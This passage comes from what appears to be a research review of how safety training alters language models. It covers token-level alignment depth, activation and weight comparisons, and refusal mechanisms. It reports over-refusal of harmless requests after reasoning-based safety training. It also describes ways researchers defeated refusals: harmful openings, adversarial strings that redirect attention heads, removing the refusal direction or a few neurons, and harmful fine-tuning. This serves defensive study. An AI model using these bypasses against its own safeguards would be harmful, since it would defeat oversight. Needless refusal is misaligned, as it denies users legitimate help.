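Between positions 20 and 100, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the curriculum (mean drops of 3.3 and 9.0 in natural log-probability). When the models were given a harmful opening, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3 8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi 1.5 9B.

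Kumar and colleagues' figure for standard DPO matters as much as the improvement, because a suppression of 3.3 that far into a response is well above zero. The DPO loss contains the log-probability of every token in the rejected answer, so it pushes down late tokens directly, even though the model would rarely write them itself. Young's covariance doesn't describe that kind of training. The 3.3 figure also conflicts with the stricter version of Lyu and colleagues' theorem, under which late predictions should barely move.

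The curriculum mainly strengthened the effect across the whole response, rather than shifting it towards later tokens. Total suppression roughly tripled, and suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose by a factor of 2.7. Replacing the reference model probably contributed, because each stage could then move as far from its new starting point as the stage before. Failure rates fell less than the token probabilities, perhaps because a model can make one harmful answer very unlikely and still give a different one instead of recovering.

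Bach and colleagues took a more direct route. While the model was generating a response, they lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them. After four-token harmful openings, this cut harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2% in the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. They then built a similar correction into the weights, partly by training the model to imitate an exaggerated version of itself:

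$$\text{teacher scores}=1.2\times\text{aligned scores}-0.2\times\text{base scores}$$

With the trained version and longer supplied openings, the rate fell from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3 8B but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Both methods amplify a difference that safety training had already made. If the small differences late in a response were side effects with no bearing on safety, as Young proposes, amplifying them should not have helped. This evidence is limited because a correction that starts at the fifth token still acts near the beginning, so the benefit may have come from early tokens.

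Reasoning-based safety training changes where in the response the model decides whether to comply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B chat models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model when it made the right decision for a conversation known to be harmful or harmless and then wrote a reply. Across five sets of conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. Using the format without training accounted for 6 points of Llama's gain and 26 points of Qwen's. The trained models also refused more harmless requests, with Qwen's refusal rate on one test rising from 7.2% to 26.4%.

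The divergence that training caused was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded after it, as Young's theorem predicts. The reward depends almost entirely on the decision, so the tokens before it can affect the reward, but most of those after it can't. When the horizon moved further into the response, the effect of training moved with it. Before any training, forcing the decision to be "refuse" produced a safe reply in every case. The models could therefore already act on that decision, and training mainly had to improve how they reached it.

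A reward can also leave the outcome undecided until the end of the response. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights, using separate rewards for examining the request's safety, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful safe advice. A model can lose some of these rewards in its last sentence, so by Young's formula even the final tokens should receive a training signal.

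Young's theorem is therefore best read as explaining which tokens reinforcement learning affects, given what the reward measures, and not as setting a general limit on how deep the effect can go. Developers have extended the effect to later tokens by changing the examples, the order of training, the format of the response or the reward.

Extending safety training beyond the first few tokens may still not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text inserted partway through a refusal could make a model stop refusing, even after many tokens. Training the Llama 2 chat model to recover from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues proposed, reduced the rate of such failures from 80.4% to 22.3%. When Lyu and colleagues instead trained recovery at whichever of 32 random positions the model handled worst, the rate fell to 3.4%.

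### Depth in the response and depth in the network

A change that affects only the first few tokens of a response can come from anywhere in the network, because a transformer passes the whole request through every layer before it writes its first token. Safety training could build a complex new mechanism for recognising danger whose only effect is to make the first word "Sorry". The divergence would then be high at the first token and near zero afterwards, and the change would count as shallow under Qi and colleagues' measurement.

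In the earlier example of a network layer with three numbers, three internal changes each raised the probability of refusing from 29% to 91%, but only one of them reshaped the computation. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, all three changes produce a divergence of about 0.85 at that token and zero after it.

Conversely, a change to the output layer alone can affect tokens late in a response. Chen and colleagues' correction to that layer applied at every position of the response and left all the earlier layers unchanged.

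The token-by-token evidence narrows down where a new mechanism could be needed. Base models can already continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training doesn't need to build that ability. Training must still connect a harmful request to the opening of a refusal, either by creating a new connection or by strengthening an existing one. The divergence at the first token is the same in both cases.

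Later in a response, a model's activations can also contain information that doesn't show up in its predictions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a response, and read the model's activations there. Those activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the response had gone, while activations at the response's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. The aligned models seem to have represented the harmfulness of their text even at positions where their predictions had largely returned to those of a base model. Determining whether they learned to do this from safety training or from pretraining would require comparing their activations with the base model's.

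## How similar a model's representations are before and after

A model's predictions can change a lot while its activations barely change, and vice versa. Researchers therefore study the internal effects of post-training by running the same texts through the model before and after training and comparing the activations. Most of these comparisons cover training for mathematics, code or general helpfulness, and only a few cover safety training.

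### Three ways to compare activations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. Researchers run $n$ texts through both networks, collect the activations at one layer in the matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text, and subtract each column's average. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

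where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the distances between texts have the same proportions in both networks. It is 0 when no direction in one network varies together with any direction in the other.

Rotating all of one network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the CKA score unchanged. Adding the same vector to every activation also leaves it unchanged, because the calculation subtracts averages. If safety training only pushed every activation equally far towards refusal, whatever the request, CKA would still be 1.

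The standard calculation also gives inflated scores when there are few texts, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which describes a version that corrects for this. With 200 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, two sets of unrelated random activations would score about 0.95. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the inflation.

Principal angles compare the regions of activation space that two models use. For each model, researchers take the $k$ directions along which its activations vary most and put them in a matrix, $Q_A$ or $Q_B$, as perpendicular columns of length one. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$:

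$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)$$

The two subspaces are the same if all the angles are 0° and orthogonal if all are 90°. Measuring these angles is similar to checking whether a monkey's neural activity stayed in its intrinsic manifold. The angles don't depend on which text produces which pattern, so reassociation would leave them at zero, though it could lower CKA. The comparison also gives the $k$ chosen directions equal weight and leaves out all the others.

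Neither measure identifies what changed. For that, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation $h$ into a list of features $z$ and then rebuild it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ and $c$ are fixed vectors. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, but training penalises large entries, so only a few are above zero for any one token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature, and researchers label the feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An autoencoder fitted to the base model has no entry for a feature that only the aligned model uses, so it will represent that feature as a mixture of the base model's features or leave it out.

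### How a new feature can escape CKA

Suppose that a base model and its aligned version have activations with only two numbers. In both models, the first number depends on the prompt's language. In the base model, the second depends on whether the prompt is a question or an instruction, but in the aligned model it depends on whether the prompt is harmful.

| Prompt | First number, both models | Second number, base model | Second number, aligned model |
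|---|---|---|---|
| English question, harmful | 4.975 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| English instruction, harmless | 4.975 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French question, harmless | −4.975 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| French instruction, harmful | −4.975 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The squares in the first column of numbers add up to 99, and those in each of the other two columns add up to 1. The three columns are uncorrelated, so the only non-zero entry in $Y^\top X$ is 99, and

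$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{99^2}{\sqrt{99^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{99^2+1^2}}=\frac{9801}{9802}\approx 0.9999$$

No straight line through the activations separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base model, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly in the aligned model. Fine-tuning can therefore add a new safety feature even when the CKA score is almost perfect.

The score hardly falls because each feature counts in proportion to the square of its variance. The small feature accounts for 1% of the variance but only about 0.01% of the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed linear CKA, describes it as weighting directions by the variance they explain. This weighting makes sense if directions with little variance are mostly noise, but a feature that determines whether the model refuses could also have little variance.

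Principal angles would not detect this change either, because both models' activations fill the same plane. If the aligned model had instead represented harmfulness with a third, previously unused number, one of the two angles would be 90°, but CKA would still be 0.9999.

The same weakness appears in real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with those that varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the activations to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with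 50% for guessing. An older measure, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and calculates the remaining mismatch, detected the change at 85% of directions, when accuracy was 70%.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers until their CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. A classifier could tell which from the real recordings, but it did worse on the adjusted numbers, even when their CKA was highest.

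Low similarity scores can mislead too. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, researchers have altered networks to reach CKA values chosen in advance while barely changing the networks' behavior. How much activations change is different from how much that change affects the answer, and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately.

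### Activations after general post-training

The highest similarity scores come from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed three models with 8 billion weights each (Granite 3.3, Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-H) through two stages of training. The first was mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on about 27 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics, code and science. The second was reinforcement learning on problems from those fields. At each stage, they ran 200 texts from each of three sources (Wikipedia, other web pages and school maths problems) through the model and averaged the activations over each text.

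For each of the three models and three kinds of text, the lowest CKA at any layer between the model before and after reinforcement learning was between 0.9993 and 0.9999. Mid-training changed the representations much more, and the pattern differed by model. In Nemotron-H, CKA with the base model fell to about 0.41 in a late layer on maths problems. Granite changed most in its final layer, where CKA fell to about 0.63 on maths and 0.89 on Wikipedia. Llama changed most on web pages, with a low of about 0.71. These drops show that CKA isn't always high on these texts, so the near-perfect scores after reinforcement learning can't be explained that way.

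In the same reinforcement learning stage, Llama's accuracy on a held-out set of maths problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6%. We would expect a gain of that size with so little change in the activations if training only reweighted existing paths. But the CKA score doesn't rule out a new feature. In a model with one dominant feature, like the one in the worked example, an unrelated feature could replace about 2.6% of the variance before CKA fell to 0.9993.

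Runwal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%, while mid-training changed over 90% by at least that much. When they skipped mid-training and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, it changed the weights about as much as it had after mid-training but improved performance far less. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore seem to have depended on the changes made in mid-training.

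The *PRISM* results are hard to apply to safety fine-tuning because the texts included no set of harmful requests. Averaging over a whole text also dilutes a change that happens at one token, such as the last one before the answer. The measured change can depend heavily on the prompts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ to compare representations before and after fine-tuning that weakened safety, separately for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter model, the change was 1.45 to 2.27 times as large on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, but in layers 12 to 16 it was slightly smaller on harmful prompts.

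The training method also affects how a model's representations change. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models that already followed instructions, each with six preference methods, on general-purpose data. They tested how well a linear classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the models' activations. PPO, the algorithm most often used for RLHF, left the classifier about as accurate as before. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, made it more accurate. DPO made it less accurate for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

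A method called ORPO also lowered accuracy in those two models, but it damaged Llama, whose average score for answer quality fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Llama's internal changes may therefore reflect this damage rather than learned preferences.

Fine-tuning can also add something quite different from the base model's activations while the overall similarity stays high. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) used LoRA to train Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 general instructions. CKA between the original and adapted activations was between 0.935 and 0.999, but CKA between the original activations and the change added by fine-tuning (adapted minus original) was as low as 0.05.

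Prasanth K also trained sparse autoencoders on the added part and compared their features with a published list for the base model. The mean principal angle between the two sets was about 74°, which Prasanth K takes as evidence that fine-tuning uses a separate region of activation space. But two random subspaces of that size (256 of 3,584 dimensions) would average about 77° apart. The features are therefore nearly unrelated to the published list, which could mean that they are new or that the autoencoders learned them poorly. Comparing two autoencoders trained on the base model would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include this comparison. The adapted models also gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so there is no sign that the additions affected behaviour.

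### What the weights show

Comparing weights avoids the problem of choosing texts. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) used singular value decomposition, which factors a weight matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and each singular value in $\Sigma$ is the strength of the link between one input direction and its matching output direction.

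They compared a small Qwen base model for mathematics with two models made from it, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to write long chains of reasoning. Each post-trained matrix was roughly

$$W_{\text{post}}\approx(U_{\text{base}}Q)\,(\alpha\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}Q)^\top$$

with a single scaling factor $\alpha$ and the same rotation $Q$ on both sides. When He and Cao replaced the instruction model's singular values with scaled ones from the base model, its score on school maths hardly changed (85.6%, compared with 85.1%). Singular values from a differently pretrained model reduced it to zero. So did undoing the rotation on one side of the attention matrices, but deriving a replacement from the other side's rotation restored the score to 84.5%.

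He and Cao conclude that post-training rotates directions that pretraining had already formed. This sounds like strong evidence for reweighting, but a small weight change of any kind would produce much the same pattern. For a square matrix, some rotation or reflection always turns one full set of perpendicular directions into another, so the existence of $Q$ is no evidence. The informative part is that the rotations on the two sides match. Let $M=U^\top\Delta W\,V$ be the weight change in the base matrix's own coordinates. To a first approximation, the rotations that mix directions $i$ and $j$ on the two sides differ by

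$$\frac{M_{ij}-M_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}$$

Each rotation has $\sigma_j^2-\sigma_i^2$ in its denominator, so it can be large when two singular values are close, even if the weights barely change. For example, if the singular values are 1.00 and 1.01 and the only change is $M_{ij}=0.004$, both sides turn by about 11°, with a difference of only about 0.1°. The matching rotations therefore mainly show that the weights changed little relative to their size. A small change could either strengthen an old path or add a new one.

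Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, looked instead at the orientation of the weight changes, in 14 comparisons between base models and aligned versions of them. For the matrices that attention uses to decide which tokens to draw on, they found the 50 directions along which the inputs vary most. They then calculated how much of the weight change $\Delta W$ fell in those directions, relative to a randomly oriented change:

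$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,\Pi\rVert_F^2\,/\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{k/d}$$

Here $\Pi$ projects onto the $k=50$ directions and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The ratio averaged 2.08. For the matrices that write into the residual stream, the 50 directions were those with the strongest effect on next-token predictions, and the ratio averaged only 1.10, close to random. Even the higher average is modest, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions a ratio of 2 means that about 2.4% of the change lies in the 50 directions.

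The form of the gradient explains the difference. Each token contributes $\delta_t a_t^\top$ to a matrix's gradient, where $a_t$ is the activation entering the matrix and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at its output. A gradient step can therefore change the matrix's response only to directions present in its inputs, which favours reuse of existing directions on the input side. The matrix's outputs are not similarly confined to directions the model already uses, so new features can appear there and become inputs to later layers.

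Ruscio and Thompson also found the pattern late in the pretraining of a small model, with a ratio of 3.30, and again when they continued training that model with ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so it is not specific to alignment. The pattern also doesn't show which matrices have to change. In another test, training only the attention matrices that read the stream gave about 83% of the improvement from training all the matrix groups, and training only those that write to it gave nearly all of the improvement.

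Their comparison of activations is closer to the monkey experiments. The leading input subspaces of base and aligned models had an average principal-angle cosine of 0.889 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.886 for Mistral 7B, compared with about 0.1 for random subspaces. The aligned models mostly stayed in the base models' main subspace. But in Olmo 2 1B, the model for which the study reports this figure, the top 50 directions held only 30% to 42% of the activations' squared length, so the activations could still have changed substantially outside those directions.

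### Activations after safety training

The most direct evidence that safety training reuses existing representations comes from the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took this direction from each chat model and measured how closely the corresponding base model's activations matched it on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The match was close for harmful instructions and weak for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers suggest that the representation exists before safety fine-tuning, which then repurposes it for refusal.

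This shows that the base models already separated the two kinds of instruction along that direction. Showing that they also used it to refuse would take a causal test. The direction might have represented only harmfulness at first, and safety training might have linked it to refusal later.

The best candidates for new features are the chat-only ones that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. One responds to sensitive content in general, another to harmful user messages, a third to unethical content about race and gender, and a fourth to the model having already refused. Chat tuning covers much more than safety, but these four features clearly relate to safety. Many features that chat tuning adds are active on the markers that separate conversation turns. Pretraining does little to train a base model to use those markers, so some of these features may represent information the base model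 already had, but at a new position in the text.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares safety training with other tasks in Gemma 3 1B. For the safety version, Chopra trained the model on 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests and refusals. Chopra then used an autoencoder built for the model before fine-tuning, with about 262,000 features, and calculated the cosine similarity between the activations before and after training, and between the feature lists before and after training.

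Chopra also identified the main directions in which training had shifted the activations, pushed the original activations along each one, and counted the features that switched on or off. Chopra classed a direction as an outlier if pushing along it switched unusually many features. Each cell below gives the values for layers 7 and 22 (of 26), in that order.

| Training task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of features | Switched features listed |
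|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.707 | 30 / 10 |
| School maths | 0.996 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.708 | 10 / 20 |
| Logical inference | 0.996 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.557 | 10 / 10 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.873 | 10 / 50 |

Safety training was the only task with more switched features in the early layer, and Chopra concludes that it acts earlier in the network than other kinds of fine-tuning. The counts support this only weakly. The study listed the ten most frequently switched features for each outlier direction, so the counts of 30 in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22 mean that it found three outlier directions in the first and one in the second. A slightly different cut-off for outliers could change the ratio. The feature similarities suggest the opposite of Chopra's conclusion, because safety training changed layer 22 much more than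 layer 7, as the other tasks did. Only two of the 30 features listed for layer 7 had labels related to safety.

The contrast between stable activations and changing features is also smaller than it looks. A cosine of 0.98 between two activations of equal length means they differ by about 20% of that length. Activations also tend to share a large constant part, which raises their cosine similarity, whereas the autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before computing features. Because the autoencoder came from the original model, it could describe changes only in terms of that model's features. The original model was already aligned, so the experiment shows the effect of extra safety training, not how a base model becomes safe.

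Training a model on a single kind of example can change its activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after training, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models.

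The trace seems to come from a theme that all the training examples share, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data mostly removed the trace. CKA would not reveal such a trace if it shifted every activation by the same amount. According to the study, narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broad chat training.

Chopra's safety data was narrow because it taught only refusal, whereas Olmo 3's safety examples were a small part of a broad mix. Training on refusals alone may push a model towards refusing even on unrelated text, an effect that a broader mix of data would prevent.

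## Which internal mechanisms change

Comparing activations shows how an aligned model differs from its base model, but not which of those differences make it refuse. To find out, researchers change one part of a model, such as a neuron, a direction or a group of weights, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Their results suggest that training can reuse an existing computation, gate it (change which inputs switch it on or off) or add a new component. Reusing or gating a computation is reweighting, but adding a component, including a new gate, is reshaping.

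Toy models give researchers the most control, but their behavior is very different from real refusals. The most direct test is to make the same change inside a base model and its aligned version, then compare the results.

### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that turns a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. One Tracr model counted how often one letter, such as *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, such as *b*.

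In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, $q$. A model could then get every answer right without learning to count *b*:

$$\text{answer}=g(f(x)),\qquad f(x)=\text{number of }a\text{'s},\qquad g(n)=n+q$$

If $q$ is 2, a string with three *a*'s and five *b*'s gets the correct answer, 5. A string with three *a*'s and one *b* also gets 5, which is wrong.

Jain and colleagues call an added step like $g$ a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added a wrapper, often in a few weights or neurons in the later half of the network. When they removed those weights or neurons, the model performed its old task again. Even with the wrapper in place, a linear classifier could still recover the old answer from the activations. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's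 stories.

Fine-tuning here reuses an old ability and adds a small step at the end, called a wrapper. The finding applies only when the old ability helps with the new task, as it did by design in these experiments. They also used only small learning rates, often ten to a thousand times smaller than in pretraining, which is reasonable because developers fine-tune real models in much the same way. Whether safety training also produces wrappers depends on whether base models already have abilities that help with it.

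### A weight change that responds to unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a toy version of safety training. Each artificial request combined operations with the text to apply them to, much as "design" can go with "bicycle" or "bomb", and the combination determined whether the request was unsafe. A small transformer first learned to carry out every request. Safety training then taught it to answer unsafe ones with a special "null" token. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

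They concluded that safety training makes small changes to the MLP weights that send unsafe inputs into the weights' null space. The null space of a matrix $W$ contains all the inputs that $W$ turns into zero. The null space of the transposed matrix, $W^\top$, contains the output directions that $W$ can never produce. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, and a change that safety training makes to it:

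$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

$W$ maps the input (1, −2) to zero, so its null space is the line through that point and the origin. The second output of $W$ is always zero, so the null space of $W^\top$ is the vertical axis. Suppose the second input is the model's estimate of how harmful a request is.

| Request | Input | Output before training | Output after training |
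|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unsafe | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.8) |
| Unsafe but disguised | (1, 0.1) | (1.05, 0) | (1.05, 0.08) |

Jain and colleagues measured the null space of $W^\top$, which contains the output directions that the old weights $W$ cannot produce. As in the table, an unsafe input keeps its old output and gains a component in these directions. "Sending unsafe inputs into the null space" therefore doesn't mean that the model discards them.

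In the last two layers of a toy model, the weight change from safety fine-tuning wrote mostly to new output directions. It responded strongly to unsafe requests and hardly at all to safe ones. After fine-tuning, a single direction also accounted for about 62% of the variance in activations for unsafe requests, compared with 12% for safe requests.

The output directions are weaker evidence than they appear. The first matrix in an MLP block normally has more outputs than inputs. If it has four times as many, its outputs span at most a quarter of the output dimensions, so a randomly oriented change would have about 87% of its length outside that span. The changes from safety training fell outside the original span much more than those from ordinary instruction training, which is more informative.

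Each output of this matrix drives one neuron, so the old weights allowed only certain combinations of neurons to be active together. Safety training added new combinations of the same neurons. This resembles the outside-manifold learning that Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys found hard.

The researchers also scaled up the weight change beyond what training had produced. This made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to disguised unsafe requests without hurting its performance on safe ones, which is evidence that the change causes refusal. Disguised requests that succeeded had activations close to those of safe requests, and the weight change barely affected those activations.

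In the toy model, safety training built a gate that outputs a new pattern of activity. This may have been necessary because the null token seems to have been introduced only at this stage, so the model had no earlier refusals to reuse. Real base models already have some. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed similar results, but those tests compared base models with chat models, so ordinary instruction training could account for some of the change.

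### How preference training reduces toxicity

Toxicity gives a cleaner comparison in real models, because researchers can apply DPO to a base model and change little else. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They wrote the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\phi(k_i\cdot x)$$

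The vector $k_i$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, $\phi$ is a non-linear function, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when active. A linear classifier trained on about 560,000 comments provided a direction for toxicity, $w$. Many of the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ was most closely aligned with $w$ made swear words or insults more likely.

On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208. DPO barely changed the weights, including those of the toxic neurons. These neurons became less active because small changes across many layers shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them.

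A small shift in the activation can greatly reduce its dot product with $k_i$, even if $k_i$ doesn't change. For example, if $k_i$ is (3, 4), moving the activation from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.05) reduces the dot product from 1.0 to 0.1.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-wrote, found this account incomplete. The researchers set selected neurons in four pre-DPO models to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did with DPO itself.

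| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Four groups of neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

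(The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two studies used different toxicity detectors.)

A neuron contributes $m_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$ to toxicity. This contribution falls if $v_i$ points towards toxicity and the neuron's activation decreases, or if $v_i$ points away from toxicity and the activation increases. In either case the activation can start out positive or negative, which gives the four groups. The earlier account covered only neurons that point towards toxicity and start out with positive activation. The later one adds neurons that push against toxicity and many neurons with small individual effects.

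The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, or 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, so the explanation is less neat than "four groups" suggests. Because Yang and colleagues left out the neurons whose contribution rose, it is unsurprising that the groups could outdo DPO at reducing toxicity. The experiment does show that the effect is spread across many neurons.

A further experiment is better evidence that DPO reuses existing neurons. The researchers shifted neurons' activations by a simple rule, based on whether each neuron pointed towards or away from toxicity, without using any weights or activations from the DPO-trained models. With suitable settings, adjusting the existing neurons this way was enough to match or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, although the text then overlapped less with real Wikipedia text.

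Both accounts describe the model reusing existing mechanisms. In the earlier one, DPO also leaves the toxic neurons in the network but makes them fire less often. Neither study found a new component, though some of the small upstream changes could amount to one. Avoiding a swear word is also simpler than recognising and declining a dangerous request, so the findings may not extend to refusals.

### Where safety sits in the weights

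For refusal, several studies point to a much smaller part of the network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite findings that 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models, that about 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect, and that changing a single neuron can bypass a model's safeguards. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that removing 3% of a model's parameters can undo its safety training.

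These results show that refusal can depend on only a few parts of the model, but not whether safety training created those parts. A mechanism learned in pretraining could be just as concentrated. A part can also be necessary for refusal and also serve other functions.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested how specific the weight changes are in five Llama and Qwen models. They calculated the difference between the base and aligned weights and found its $k$ leading directions, the columns of $U_k$. They then fine-tuned the aligned model again, on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change $\Delta_T$ that lay in those directions:

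$$\tilde\Delta_T=U_kU_k^\top\Delta_T$$

The leading directions contained about the same share of the change from harmful training as of the change from maths training. If they were specific to safety, they should contain more of the change from harmful training. Keeping them improved maths more than keeping the same number of random directions, but it also made the model more harmful after harmful training. The difference could be small. With 75% of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 with the leading directions and 3.55 with random ones.

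The researchers also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the leading directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths performance. When they compared the directions of different weight changes, the changes from safety training and harmful training were never the most similar pair. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

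This fits reuse better than a separate safety component, but a small separate component is still possible. A narrow path to refusal might contribute little to the leading directions, which are those in which the weights changed most. Also, the study's "safety-tuned" models were base models trained on safe answers. That training teaches a model to answer like an assistant as well as to be safe, so some of the entanglement may come from the data.

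### The refusal direction before and after training

Studies of activations have produced a more specific result than studies of weights. In each of the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, refusal depended largely on a single direction in the model's activations. They calculated a candidate direction at each layer and token position between the instruction and the answer, then chose the one that gave the most control over refusal while changing other behaviour least. Removing that direction left most models' scores about the same on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but consistently lowered scores on a test of truthfulness.

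They also traced part of the path in a small Qwen model. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the user's instruction. A nonsense string designed to defeat refusal shifted their attention to itself, and the signal along the direction dropped. The heads therefore seem to carry information from the instruction into the direction, which then leads to refusal. The researchers don't claim to know what the direction represents, which could be refusal or something like harm or danger.

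Base models' activations also line up with this direction. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that adding a refusal direction, taken from either the base or the chat version, made base models refuse over 88% of harmful instructions, but also made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction from the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B almost eliminated their refusals. These two models therefore had a working path from the direction to refusal before chat training, and the simplest reading is that chat training strengthened it.

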